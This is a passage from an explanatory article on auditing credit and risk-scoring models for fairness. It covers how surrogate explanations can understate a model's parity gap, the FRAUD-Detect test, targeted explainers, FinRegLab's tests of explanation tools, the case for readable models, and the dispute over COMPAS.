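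Two almost equally accurate models could therefore favour opposite sexes. Limiting the size to nine weights cut the range from 26 points to 8, which suggests an auditor can reduce a provider's freedom by requiring a very small surrogate. But the smaller range lay entirely on one side of zero. A strict size limit can exclude both misleading surrogates and those that show the model's true gap, as the two-split cap did for the lender.

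*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2021 study, found a similar spread among more complex surrogates. It studied copies that an outsider makes of a commercial model by querying it. The researchers made a neural-network copy of each target model and generated thousands of slight variants of it. The variants kept a high fidelity, but their parity gaps and differences in equal opportunity varied noticeably when the task was to predict income from US census data, and hardly at all when it was to predict whether people had moved house. On the income task, some of the most faithful variants still changed the copy's prediction for 8% to 10% of people. The study looked only at variants close to a single copy, so it may have understated the spread.

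### The surrogate's gap in terms of its error rates

The signed-error identity gives the size of a surrogate's error but doesn't distinguish between wrong approvals and wrong rejections. Shamsabadi and colleagues derive a formula that does. For each group, let

- p be the model's approval rate,
- T be the true-positive rate, the share of the model's approvals that the surrogate also approves, and
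- F be the false-positive rate, the share of the model's rejections that the surrogate approves.

The surrogate approves a fraction T of the people the model approves and a fraction F of the rest, so in group A

surrogate's approval rate = p_A × T_A + (1 − p_A) × F_A,

and likewise in B. Subtracting B's rate from A's and rearranging gives

gap of g = (p_A − p_B)(T_B − F_B) + p_A(T_A − T_B) + (1 − p_A)(F_A − F_B).

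If both groups have the same T and the same F, the last two terms are zero, and

gap of g = (T − F) × gap of f.

Since T − F is below 1 for any imperfect surrogate, equal error rates always shrink the gap. For the lender's larger tree, T − F is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, which is why its gap is 18 points. The gap shrinks because random mistakes make the groups' approval rates more similar. If T equals F, the surrogate's decisions are unrelated to the model's, and it approves both groups at the same rate.

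### Equal error rates or the right gap

Shamsabadi and colleagues derive from this formula the theorem that nobody can completely eliminate fairwashing if the black-box model has a parity gap. By fairwashing they mean any amount by which the surrogate understates the gap, whether deliberate or not. They call the shrinkage in the first term "irreducible".

A small example contradicts the theorem as stated. Suppose a surrogate matches the model on everyone in A, but in B it approves 50 people the model rejects and rejects 50 the model approves. It still approves 600 people in B, so its gap is exactly 20 points even though its fidelity is only 99%.

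The formula shows why nothing is lost. In A, T is 1 and F is 0. In B, T is 550/600, or 0.917, and F is 50/1,400, or 0.036. The three terms are then

17.6 + 4.2 − 1.8 = 20 points.

The first term has shrunk by 2.4 points, as the theorem requires, but the differences between the groups' error rates exactly offset the shrinkage. The proof covers only cases where the error rates are equal or differ in a way that doesn't offset it.

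When a model has a nonzero gap between groups, a surrogate can have equal error rates across groups or preserve the gap, but not both, unless it agrees with the model about everyone. If its error rates are equal, its gap is (T − F) × the model's gap, where T and F are its true and false positive rates measured against the model. The two gaps match only if T − F = 1, which requires T = 1 and F = 0, so the surrogate must agree with the model about everyone.

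This happens because the model approves the two groups at different rates. To keep a group's approval rate unchanged, the surrogate must wrongly approve as many applicants as it wrongly rejects. Among the lender's applicants in B, 50 mistakes of each kind are 8.3% of the 600 approvals but 3.6% of the 1,400 rejections. In A, where the model approves half, equal numbers of mistakes are also equal percentages. A surrogate that makes mistakes at the same two rates in both groups therefore cannot preserve both approval rates.

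Equal error rates are equalized odds with the model's decisions in place of the true outcomes. The conflict therefore resembles an older one, which Chouldechova identified and Zhao and Gordon restate. When base rates differ, an imperfect classifier that satisfies equalized odds can't also be equally reliable in both groups when it makes a particular prediction.

The "irreducible" part of an understatement isn't fixed either, because it depends on which group's error rates are used in the formula's first term, and that choice is arbitrary. The two-split tree understates the model's 20-point disparity by 10 points. Shrinkage accounts for 8.1 of those points if the first term uses B's error rates but only 3.9 if it uses A's, and the differences between the groups account for the rest. An auditor therefore can't use the formula to decide how much of an understatement the provider could have avoided.

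### FRAUD-Detect

Shamsabadi and colleagues turned the formula into a test, FRAUD-Detect, for surrogates that a provider has deliberately made to look fair. They reason that an unmanipulated surrogate makes similar mistakes in both groups, while one that understates the disparity has to make different mistakes in each. It might approve too many people in the group the model disfavours, or too few in the other.

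The auditor needs the surrogate's decisions, the model's decisions and the group labels for the people who complained. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each group, calculate T, F and their complements, 1 − F (the model's rejections that the surrogate also rejects) and 1 − T (the model's approvals that it rejects).
2. Measure how far the two lists of four rates differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. For each rate, multiply A's value by the natural logarithm of A's value over B's, then add the four results.
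3. Report fairwashing if the total exceeds a threshold.

The divergence is zero when the groups have identical error rates. It depends on which group comes first, and it is infinite if a rate is zero in the second group but not in the first.

The lender's surrogates show what the test responds to. The model's gap is 20 points throughout.

| Surrogate | Fidelity | Gap shown | Divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
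| Larger tree, equal error rates | 95% | 18 points | 0 |
| Two-split tree | 88% | 10 points | 0.08 |
| 50 mistakes of each kind in B | 99% | 20 points | 0.12 |
| Third tree, 400 wrong approvals in B | 96% | 0 | 0.34 |

The test clearly flags the third tree. It would also flag the surrogate that agreed with the model on 90% of each group and showed no gap, because that surrogate wrongly rejects people only in A and wrongly approves people only in B. But at a threshold of 0.1, it would pass the two-split tree, which shows only half the gap, and flag the only surrogate that reproduces the gap correctly. This happens because equal error rates conflict with preserving the gap, so a test that favours equal error rates must penalise some surrogates that reproduce the disparity correctly.

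Shamsabadi and colleagues tested decision trees and logistic regressions as surrogates for four kinds of black-box model on three datasets. The divergence did rise as surrogates understated the disparity more. When the gap shown by trees imitating a random forest on COMPAS data halved, their divergence quadrupled.

They also considered a provider who knows about the test and looks for the fairest surrogate that still passes. In their main example, again on COMPAS data, the black-box model had a parity gap of 0.214.

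| Threshold | Smallest gap among surrogates that pass |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.107 |

The provider could conceal the whole gap under the looser threshold and about half of it under the stricter one. Shamsabadi and colleagues describe the test as robust because a strict threshold rules out a surrogate that shows no gap. That is an improvement, but an auditor who relied on the test could still report a disparity of 11 points when the true one was 21. The surrogates matched this model on only about 66% to 85% of cases, so the auditor would have had reason to distrust many of them before running the test.

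A strict threshold also causes false alarms. On COMPAS data, surrogates that barely understated the disparity had average divergences between 0.10 and 0.17, depending on the model, so a threshold of 0.1 would flag many of them. Surrogates that understated it much more averaged between 0.16 and 0.26, and individual results varied enough for the two groups to overlap.

The people who complain may be too few or too similar for the test to work. If all of them were rejected, the auditor has none of the model's approvals and can't calculate T. Even a random sample of 500 of the lender's applicants would include only about 30 people in B whom the model approved. If the true T were 90%, an estimate from 30 people would have a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, which is larger than the 8-point difference in T between A and B for the surrogate with 50 mistakes of each kind.

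### Counting the gap and proving intent

An auditor who has the data to run FRAUD-Detect can instead count the parity gaps of the model and the surrogate directly, and the difference between them is exactly the amount by which the surrogate understates the model's disparity. The same objection applies to the range of unfairness among high-fidelity surrogates, since the auditor needs the model's decisions to measure fidelity. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) explains that a provider can alter the model's answers during an audit. False answers would make the direct count wrong, but they would distort FRAUD-Detect's results too.

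Shamsabadi and colleagues argue that a difference between the surrogate's disparity and the model's doesn't show that the provider intended to deceive. Several innocent design choices can change a surrogate's disparity, and imperfect fidelity tends to shrink it. In some of their runs, surrogates fitted without regard to fairness also looked fairer than the model. They designed FRAUD-Detect to distinguish these unintended differences from deliberate fairwashing.

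They are right that the difference between the gaps doesn't show intent, but unequal error rates don't show it either. The two-split tree has a higher false-positive rate in B than in A (22% compared with 10%) only because a size limit removed the split on postcode. Surrogates also fit some groups worse than others when the model applies a different rule to each group, or when the training data cover one group poorly. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes comparing fidelity across subgroups as a way to detect fairwashing, but notes that an imperfect surrogate will always show some divergence.

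The auditor can get better evidence of intent by comparing the provider's surrogate with others of the same kind. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) finds that a random choice among equally accurate models gives a much less fair model than a deliberate search for the fairest one. If the same is true of surrogates, a provider is unlikely to get one of the fairest by luck. However, providers don't choose surrogates at random. A standard tree-building program with a tight size limit may produce a small disparity every time, even if the provider didn't intend it.

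An auditor can allow for the effect of a surrogate's size limit by fitting another surrogate of the same class and size to the same decisions, without considering fairness. Suppose the auditor's tree has 95% fidelity and shows a gap of 17 points, while the lender's has 94% and shows 2. The lender should then have to explain how it built its tree. If both trees show 2 points, the size limit is a more likely cause of the understatement than the lender's motives.

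The provider's intent matters if the auditor wants to penalise it for the explanation, but not for deciding whether to rely on the surrogate. The two-split tree understates the model's disparity by 10 points whether the lender chose it to mislead or took the first tree the program produced. An auditor who can measure the disparity in both the model and the tree has enough reason to reject the tree.

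Some explanations, such as a list of the features that mattered most, make no predictions, so counting can't show that they are misleading. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes AXE, a measure of explanation quality for such lists. The paper tests AXE on models that relied on a protected feature but led LIME and SHAP to name harmless features instead. AXE always gave the correct explanation a better score than the misleading ones.

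## Choosing what a simplified explanation should preserve

The lender's two-split tree agrees with the model on 88% of applicants but shows only half the parity gap, because the program used its second split on credit history. Suppose the auditor makes the program split on postcode instead. The new tree rejects everyone with high debts and everyone from the disfavoured postcodes, and approves the rest. Its agreement with the model falls to 86.5%. If group B accounts for 400 of the 1,200 applicants with lower debts and short histories, and for 500 of the 950 applicants with lower debts in the disfavoured postcodes, the new tree approves 54% of A and 35% of B. That gap of 19 points is close to the model's 20, even though the new tree agrees with the model on fewer applicants than the first tree did.

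Adding a fairness penalty to the fitting procedure can influence what a short explanation leaves out, as can choosing the explanation's features based on the audit's question.

### A regulator who sees only a summary

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) presents a theory of which features an explanation should use. In its setting, a lender builds a credit-scoring model and wants only to predict repayment accurately. A regulator also wants accurate predictions, but cares about something the lender ignores, such as the difference between two groups' average scores. The regulator cannot follow the lender's model, because it is too complicated or because the lender keeps it confidential. Instead, the regulator receives an explanation in the form of a linear regression of the model's scores on a few features.

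The regulator uses the explanation as a constraint. It fixes the coefficients that the regression must show, and the lender may use any model that produces them. Blattner and colleagues prove that the lender will then choose

new score = (regulator's coefficients × explained features) + r(x),

where r(x) is the part of the lender's own preferred model that the regression leaves out. The regulator fully controls the first term and has no influence on the second, so a great deal depends on which features the explanation includes.

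An agnostic explainer picks the features that capture as much as possible of the model's average behaviour, which is the goal of most explanation tools. A targeted explainer picks the features that best account for the difference between the lender's preferred model and the regulator's. If the regulator is concerned about a gap between groups, these are the features that best predict group membership, whether or not they predict repayment.

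Suppose the lender's score is

0.80 − 0.30 × (high debts) − 0.20 × (disfavoured postcode),

where each feature is 1 or 0. High debts are equally common in both groups, at 40%. The disfavoured postcodes are home to 10% of A and 50% of B, and debts and postcode are unrelated. B's average score is then 0.20 × (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.08 lower than A's, entirely because of postcode. If the explanation has room for only one feature, the choice looks like this:

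| Feature kept | R² with the model's scores | Gap in average scores that it shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High debts (agnostic) | 0.79 | 0 |
| Postcode (targeted) | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Debts explain more of the variation in the scores because they have a larger effect and divide the applicants more evenly. But a regulator who sees only the coefficient on debts can't remove the gap, which stays at 0.08 whatever that coefficient is. Setting the coefficient on postcode to zero removes the gap, so the regulator needs to see that coefficient.

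An explanation can be targeted too narrowly at the gap between groups. The group label is the best predictor of group membership, but an explanation that used only that label would not show which of the model's features account for the gap.

The regulator could instead require the lender to use a simple model. Blattner and colleagues show that this policy is worse for the regulator whenever a few features can summarise the disagreement between regulator and lender better than they can summarise the regulator's ideal model. For example, one feature may be enough to summarise a disagreement about postcode, while a good prediction of repayment may need hundreds.

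### The credit-bureau study

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 US credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They used 80% of the files to train boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, to predict repayment from 518 variables. They kept race and ethnicity, which they inferred from names and addresses, out of the model. Each explanation used five variables. There are about 300 billion ways to choose five from 518, so they used the lasso, a form of regression that drops weak variables, to find a good set.

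The agnostic explainer mostly chose variables about missed payments and debt collection. The targeted explainer chose variables about access to credit and how people use it, such as the average limit on a person's cards. The table shows results on the held-out files when the lender approved everyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%.

| Model | Approval gap (points) | Gap in average scores (points) | Mean squared error |
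| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees, no constraint | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Boosted trees, agnostic explainer | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees, targeted explainer | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Five-variable model, lender's choice | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Five-variable model, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

The targeted explainer eliminated the approval gap and was almost as accurate as the agnostic one. However, most of the improvement came from having any constraint at all. The gap in average scores, which the regulator in the study was trying to reduce, fell from 10.1 to 4.6 points with the agnostic explainer and only a little further with the targeted one. The approval gap could also reappear if a lender moved its cut-off away from 85%. The test files included only about 12,000 people from minorities, so the margin of error on an approval gap is somewhat under one point,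 which makes the difference between a gap of 0.9 and zero less impressive than it looks.

According to the introduction in the July 2023 version of the paper, a very simple model reduced the approval gap "by only 1.0 percentage points". The results table shows that the gap fell from 4.5 points *to* 1.0, or to 1.8 if the lender chose the simple model. Simple models therefore removed well over half of the approval gap. Their disadvantage in this study was that they predicted repayment worse.

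Blattner and colleagues also studied a regulator who worries about loan losses in a recession. The choice of explainer hardly mattered in this case, as the squared error in a recession fell from 0.178 to 0.156 with either one. Variables that predict default in general also identify the people likely to default in a recession, so the two explainers selected similar information. The researchers say both parties would prefer the constrained boosted trees to any simple model, but their figures for this case don't fully support that. The study weights the lender's error 80% on normal times and 20% on a recession, which gives an average of 0.131 under the targeted constraint and 0.123 with a five-variable model the lender chooses itself.

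### What a targeted explanation misses

An auditor has to know the concern before choosing the features. An explanation built to show how the lender treats group B may omit how it treats applicants over 60, with no sign of the omission. An auditor with query access can fit a new explanation for each new concern, but one who depends on the provider has to request each one. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025), in *Regulating Algorithms*, distinguish the stage of a model's life that a legal rule targets from the stage at which someone checks compliance. Checking after deployment can help because the auditor can then aim the explanation at complaints already received.

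A more serious difficulty is that the lender can still change anything the explanation omits. Suppose the regulator has set the coefficient on postcode to zero, so that the score is 0.80 for people with lower debts and 0.50 for people with high debts, wherever they live. In the disfavoured postcodes only, the lender then adds 0.10 to the scores of people with lower debts and subtracts 0.15 from the scores of people with high debts. Since 60% of residents have lower debts and 40% have high debts, the changes average out to zero. The coefficient on postcode therefore stays at zero, and the groups' average scores are still equal. But if the cut-off is 0.45, the lender rejects only people who both have high debts and live in a disfavoured postcode. They make up 4% of A and 20% of B, a parity gap of 16 points that the explanation doesn't show. Adding debts to the regression wouldn't reveal the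 gap either, because the rule depends on the combination of debts and postcode.

The credit-bureau study did not test for this kind of evasion. Blattner and colleagues calculated the lender's response from their theorem, which assumes that the lender cares only about accuracy, not about preserving the gap. Even an honest lender could end up with such a rule if the combination of features happened to predict default. An auditor should therefore count approvals as well as read the coefficients.

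Both kinds of explainer leave most of the model undescribed. If the auditor can get two short explanations, it makes sense to ask for an agnostic one to look for unexpected behaviour and a targeted one to examine the concern that prompted the audit.

### FinRegLab's tests of explanation tools

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a study for the US non-profit FinRegLab, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested tools from seven companies alongside open-source versions of LIME and SHAP. Blattner and Spiess, who both worked on the study, also wrote the theory of targeted explainers, so the two studies are not fully independent. The models predicted credit-card default from real credit-bureau data, but the researchers and the companies built them for the study. Lenders' own models go through much more revision.

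In one test, each tool named the four features that mattered most in the rejection of each of 3,000 applicants. The researchers then looked for other applicants with nearly the same values on those four features. If the four features really account for the rejection, the model should reject the similar applicants too. For the complex models, which used hundreds of features, the results were:

| How the tool chose the four features | Similar applicants whom the model would accept |
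| --- | --- |
| SHAP, largest contributions towards rejection | 4% |
| LIME | 28% |
| At random | 33% |

LIME was barely better than chance here. It did better on a logistic regression, where the figure was 18%, compared with 27% for random features.

Some tools ranked SHAP's contributions by absolute size, so their lists could include a feature that had *helped* the applicant. With these tools, the model would have accepted up to 24% of the similar applicants. The tools all used contributions from the same method and differed mainly in which four they kept. This is good evidence that the features in a short explanation should be chosen to suit its purpose, since a rejected applicant has little use for a list that includes her strengths.

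Even the best lists only partly explained the rejections. When the researchers improved all four features, the complex models approved at most 15% of the rejected applicants. Each of several hundred features has a small effect, and the features tend to be correlated.

The companies also listed ten features behind the difference between minority and majority applicants. The tools that did well considered both how strongly each feature was related to group membership and how much it mattered to the model. Tools that used only the relationship with group membership did badly. This qualifies the theory of targeted explainers, which picks features by how well they predict the group. In a regression, a feature that predicts the group but doesn't affect the score will get a coefficient near zero, so the regulator can see that it is harmless. A list of features has no coefficients, so the regulator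 may blame a feature that the model hardly uses.

No tool was best at every task. Blattner, Stark and colleagues also found that even an accurate list of the features causing a disparity was not a good guide to fixing it. Dropping those features from a model barely reduced the disparity and made predictions much worse. Automated searches for fairer models produced models with less disparity and better predictions than dropping the features did.

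### The case for models that need no surrogate

So far we have assumed that the lender uses a model nobody can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that it shouldn't for decisions like these. If an explanation matched the model everywhere, the lender could use the explanation instead, so any explanation that is still needed alongside the model must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about 10% of applicants, and an applicant can't tell whether it is wrong about her. Anyone looking for faults also has to check both the model and the explanation. With a readable model, there is only one model to check, and it shows exactly how each decision is computed.

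This argument is very strong for a rejected applicant who wants to know why. It is weaker for an auditor who wants to measure a gap between groups, because the auditor can estimate a surrogate's errors from a sample and correct for them. Some errors don't matter to the audit. For example, the one-feature explanation based on postcode was wrong about everyone with high debts but still got the gap exactly right.

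Rudin also argues that lenders can get a readable model without giving up accuracy, at least when the data consist of meaningful variables such as debts and payment history. One of her examples is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, which had error rates similar to those of COMPAS in one Florida county. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, most defendants' records will contain a mistake.

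Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on luck, which no model can predict. When outcomes are this noisy, many different models predict about equally well, so the Rashomon set is large. Simple functions can often approximate complicated ones, so a large set probably contains a simple model. The argument does not extend to problems with little noise, such as identifying the object in a photo, where the correct answer does not depend on luck. Complicated networks have a large advantage in image and language tasks.

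She adds that readability can improve accuracy. When she predicted manhole fires in New York using records going back to the 1880s, complicated methods did no better than logistic regression. But engineers could read the logistic regression, and correcting the data in response to their comments helped more than any change of method.

According to the theory, an accurate simple model is likely to exist when outcomes are noisy. The theory doesn't guarantee one for a particular lender or predict how short it will be.

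### What readable models cost in accuracy

Recent comparisons mostly support Rudin, but very short models are an important exception. The comparisons use AUC, where a drop of 0.01 means that the model ranks one more out of every hundred pairs of positive and negative cases in the wrong order.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares an explainable boosting machine, a mostly additive model, with nine alternatives. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) uses 40 datasets, 16 of them synthetic, and includes two models designed to be compact. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) fits an additive model directly to the outcomes and compares it with a black box. The two credit-card studies also compare simple and complicated models.

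| Data | Readable model | AUC | Complicated model | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cardiovascular screening | Explainable boosting machine | 0.843 | Best alternative | 0.844 |
| 40 datasets | Explainable boosting machine | 0.919 | Boosted trees | 0.917 |
| 40 datasets | Two compact models | 0.905 and 0.911 | Boosted trees | 0.917 |
| Additive-model comparison | Additive model | 0.900 | Black box | 0.917 |
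| Credit-bureau study | Linear model, 518 variables | 0.860 | Boosted trees | 0.867 |
| FinRegLab | Logistic regression, 44 variables | 0.820 | Boosted trees, 652 variables | 0.871 |

Explainable boosting machines usually match the best complicated models, but with 518 variables, the reader could face hundreds of curves, each clear by itself. The compact models lose about one point, and the credit-card results suggest that a lender could lose more by discarding most of its variables. Short models can also take longer to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found this significantly true of those designed to be sparse.

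The simple model in the credit-bureau study had five variables, and Rudin had warned in 2018 that anyone can create an artificial trade-off by removing parts of a model. A linear model with all 518 variables had a squared error of 0.0959, close to the boosted trees' 0.0934 and far below the five-variable model's 0.1103. Even a logistic regression on a single commercial credit score, which condenses much of a credit file, had a lower error than the five-variable model, at 0.1031. The study therefore shows that a constrained black box can beat a crude model, but it did not include the sparse additive models and optimised trees that Rudin recommends.

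*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* defends the opposite policy. Its black box was 0.017 better than the additive model, and additive explanations of the black box lost only 1% to 2% of R² at levels of feature correlation typical of tabular data. A lender could keep the extra accuracy and still show the auditor nearly everything an additive model would have shown. But this holds for average behaviour and doesn't protect against a rule like the one that combined debts and postcode.

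A readable model is not necessarily fair. In FinRegLab's tests, the logistic regression approved minority applicants at 66% of the majority's rate, compared with 73% for boosted trees and 81% for a neural network. Nobody had revised these models for fairness, and Blattner, Stark and colleagues caution that this ranking may contradict lenders' experience. Readability also doesn't help if the provider keeps the model secret, as with COMPAS, which Rudin believes would be quite readable if its owner published it.

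Rudin has suggested banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) goes further and says policy-makers have grounds to require readable models by default for many such decisions. Rudin's weaker proposal, which is easier for an auditor to adopt, is to require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. If the accuracy of the lender's best readable model is within a point of its black box's, the auditor can reasonably ask why the lender needs the black box for future applicants. The black box would still need an audit because the lender has already used it to reject 5,400 people.

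## Whether the explanation gives the model's actual reasons

An applicant who asks why she was rejected needs to know which facts the model used. Even a surrogate that matches the model's decision for every applicant can identify the wrong facts.

### The same decisions for different reasons

The lender might use either of two simple models. One approves everyone who earns at least $40,000. The other ignores income and approves everyone who lives in one of 30 listed postcodes. Suppose that 4,600 of the 10,000 applicants earn at least $40,000, and that they are also the only applicants who live in the listed postcodes. The two models make the same 10,000 decisions. A tree that splits on income agrees with either model about every applicant and shows the same 20-point parity gap. It passes every test of output fidelity and fairness preservation on these records, but it is wrong as an explanation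 of the postcode model.

The models differ only on people who aren't in the records. If someone who lives outside the listed postcodes gets a raise from $30,000 to $45,000, the income model will approve her and the postcode model won't. Internal fidelity, the agreement between the stated reasons and what the output depends on, therefore concerns how the output responds when an input changes. Past records show this only if they include people who have one feature without the other. Real data usually includes a few. If 200 applicants broke the pattern, the income tree would still agree with the postcode model 98% of the time, and those 200 would be the auditor's only evidence of the real reason.

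This definition ignores how the model computes its output. Shanklin and colleagues mention a rival view, that an explanation is faithful only if it follows the model's internal computation. On that view, two programs that give the same output for every possible input could need different explanations. An auditor limited to queries can't tell such programs apart, and so has to use the behavioural definition.

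### Tests on models whose reasons are known

*Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) lists three ways to test internal fidelity. A tester can explain a model whose reasons are already visible, compare explanations of the surrogate with explanations of the original model, or alter the features an explanation names and see whether the output changes.

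To compare explanations, DFKI suggests running a method such as SHAP on both models and measuring how much their top features overlap. This comparison can find perfect agreement between two models that use different features. In the example above, income and postcode always go together, so SHAP splits the credit equally between them if it fills in unknown features from people who share the applicant's known ones. For an approved applicant, the output exceeds the average approval rate by 0.54, and SHAP assigns 0.27 to each feature, whichever model made the decision.

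Tests on transparent models avoid this problem because the right answer is known. Velmurugan and colleagues use two measures:

- Precision is the share of the features named by the explanation that the model really used.
- Recall is the share of the features the model used that the explanation names.

Suppose a decision tree classifies a patient as diabetic from her glucose level and number of pregnancies, and the explanation lists glucose, age and blood pressure. The explanation's precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1/2.

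In a larger study, *Through the looking glass* (2023), Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues trained 35 transparent models on 14 datasets and explained them with four methods. One of these, ACV, fits a random forest as a surrogate for the whole model, then looks for the smallest set of features that keeps the output the same with high probability. The table shows precision and recall for three models trained on COMPAS data.

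| Transparent model | LIME | SHAP | ACV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 0.96 / 0.26 | 1.00 / 0.26 | 0.70 / 0.35 |
| Logistic regression | 0.56 / 0.57 | 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.32 / 0.55 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.25 / 0.38 |

With the decision tree, LIME and SHAP listed almost only relevant features but left out about three-quarters of the features on the applicant's path through the tree. LIME did very badly on naive Bayes, where features have strongly nonlinear effects. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of model the provider uses can't tell which of these results applies.

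ACV's results are most relevant to surrogates. The researchers tuned its random forest until it matched the models' predictions well, but for linear regressions on three of the datasets, ACV named none of the features with the largest weights. They conclude that high external fidelity did not bring high internal fidelity. However, ACV scored poorly partly because it sometimes found no set of features that met its own standard.

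Even with a transparent model, the tester has to decide what counts as a reason. For regressions, Velmurugan and colleagues treated the features with the largest weights as the reasons. SHAP multiplies each weight by how far the person's value for that feature is from the average, so a person with average debts gets zero for debts, however heavily the model weights them. SHAP's low scores on regressions partly reflect this difference. The researchers warn that a method that works on a simple model may fail on a complicated one.

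### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, is the best-known case in which outsiders disagreed about a model's reasons. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of scores from Broward County, Florida. It found that African Americans who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as whites to be wrongly labelled "high risk", according to Duke Today's *Opening the Lid on Criminal Sentencing Software* (2017). Anyone with the scores, outcomes and group labels can check this by counting.

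According to ORCAA's *ProPublica report* (2016), a summary by an algorithm-auditing firm, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get higher scores, and 77% more likely to get higher violent-crime scores, after controlling for prior crimes, future reoffending, age and gender. These figures come from a logistic regression fitted to the scores, which is in effect a surrogate model.

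*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) argues that this surrogate gave the wrong reason. ProPublica's regression grouped defendants into three broad age bands and ignored age differences within each band. COMPAS scores fall steeply with age, especially among the young, and race is correlated with age in these data. Suppose the black defendants in a band are on average three years younger than the white defendants, and the raw score falls by 0.056 points a year. The black defendants' scores will average about 0.17 points higher even if COMPAS ignores race, and the regression will attribute that difference to race.

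To isolate the effect of age on COMPAS scores without seeing most of the questionnaire, Rudin and colleagues assumed that the score is a sum of separate terms and that no term unrelated to age lowers it. The lowest score at each age then belongs to someone for whom those other terms are zero, so the lower edge of a plot of scores against age shows the age term. The formula in the COMPAS guide multiplies age by a fixed weight, which would make this edge a straight line. But the edge was curved. For the general score, it fell by 0.056 points a year up to about age 33, by 0.033 up to about 50, and by 0.021 after that.

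Northpointe, the company that owns COMPAS, replied that the guide's formula was an informal description for practitioners and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, answer that the description was an equation and that practitioners and reporters could easily read it as one. A provider's own documentation may therefore be wrong about how a model works, even if nobody meant to deceive.

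After subtracting the age term, Rudin and colleagues tried to predict the rest of the score from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error of a linear model for the general score only from 0.573 to 0.562, and it helped three more-flexible methods about as little. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

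These small improvements are weaker evidence than they look. If half the defendants were black and race were unrelated to the other inputs, a gap of about 0.22 points between the groups would produce the same improvement. For a defendant under 33, being four years younger changes the score by the same amount. A consistent difference of that size could matter to a defendant, although it hardly changes the average error. But it wouldn't prove that COMPAS uses race, because Rudin and colleagues had none of the 22 questionnaire items about work, education and substance abuse. Answers to some of these, such as how hard a defendant finds it to get a job above minimum wage, may differ by race.

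ProPublica's regression therefore doesn't establish that race, or a stand-in for it, raises COMPAS scores, but the reply doesn't rule it out either. The difference in wrongful "high risk" labels also remains, though Rudin and colleagues show that a model using only age is as unfair by that measure. Two models can have the same disparity, or make the same decisions, for different reasons.

Other reconstructions of COMPAS have similar weaknesses. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) describes one by Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin, who attributed about 60% of the violent-crime score to age. Rudin and colleagues agree that age matters a lot, but object that in a model fitted to a few known features, age will also pick up the effects of unknown features correlated with it. The same objection applies to Tan and colleagues' additive mimic model. Querying COMPAS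 would have settled much of this, since anyone able to submit the same defendant at two ages could have seen how age changed the score.

### Three measures, and a case where they disagree

When an auditor can query the model, the usual test of internal fidelity is to change features and see how the model's score changes. There are many versions of this test, and Shanklin and colleagues examine three well-known ones in detail. Let s(x) be the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of rejection. An explanation is either a list φ of importance values, one per feature, or a set R of features named as the reasons.

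Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, tests whether the importance values predict how the score changes:

infidelity = average over I of ( φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )².

Here I is a change subtracted from the input, and φ·I adds up each feature's change multiplied by its importance. Lower is better.

DeYoung and colleagues introduced the other two in 2020, for explanations that pick out words in a text:

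sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept),

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed).

A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, meaning the named features are enough to support the output by themselves, and a high comprehensiveness score, meaning the output falls without them. With tabular data such as a loan application, the tester can't delete a feature like income, so they replace it with a reference value, such as the income of a typical approved applicant.

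Suppose the lender's model rejects anyone who has high debts or a short credit history, and an applicant has both. Her rejection score is 1, while someone with neither problem would score 0. To calculate infidelity, the tester removes one problem at a time.

| Explanation | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debts only (φ = 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both equally (φ = ½, ½) | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
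| Neither (φ = 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An explanation that names only the applicant's debts is fully sufficient, because high debts alone lead to rejection. It scores zero on comprehensiveness, because without the debts she would still be rejected for her short history. If she reads the explanation as advice, she will pay off her debts, apply again and be turned down.

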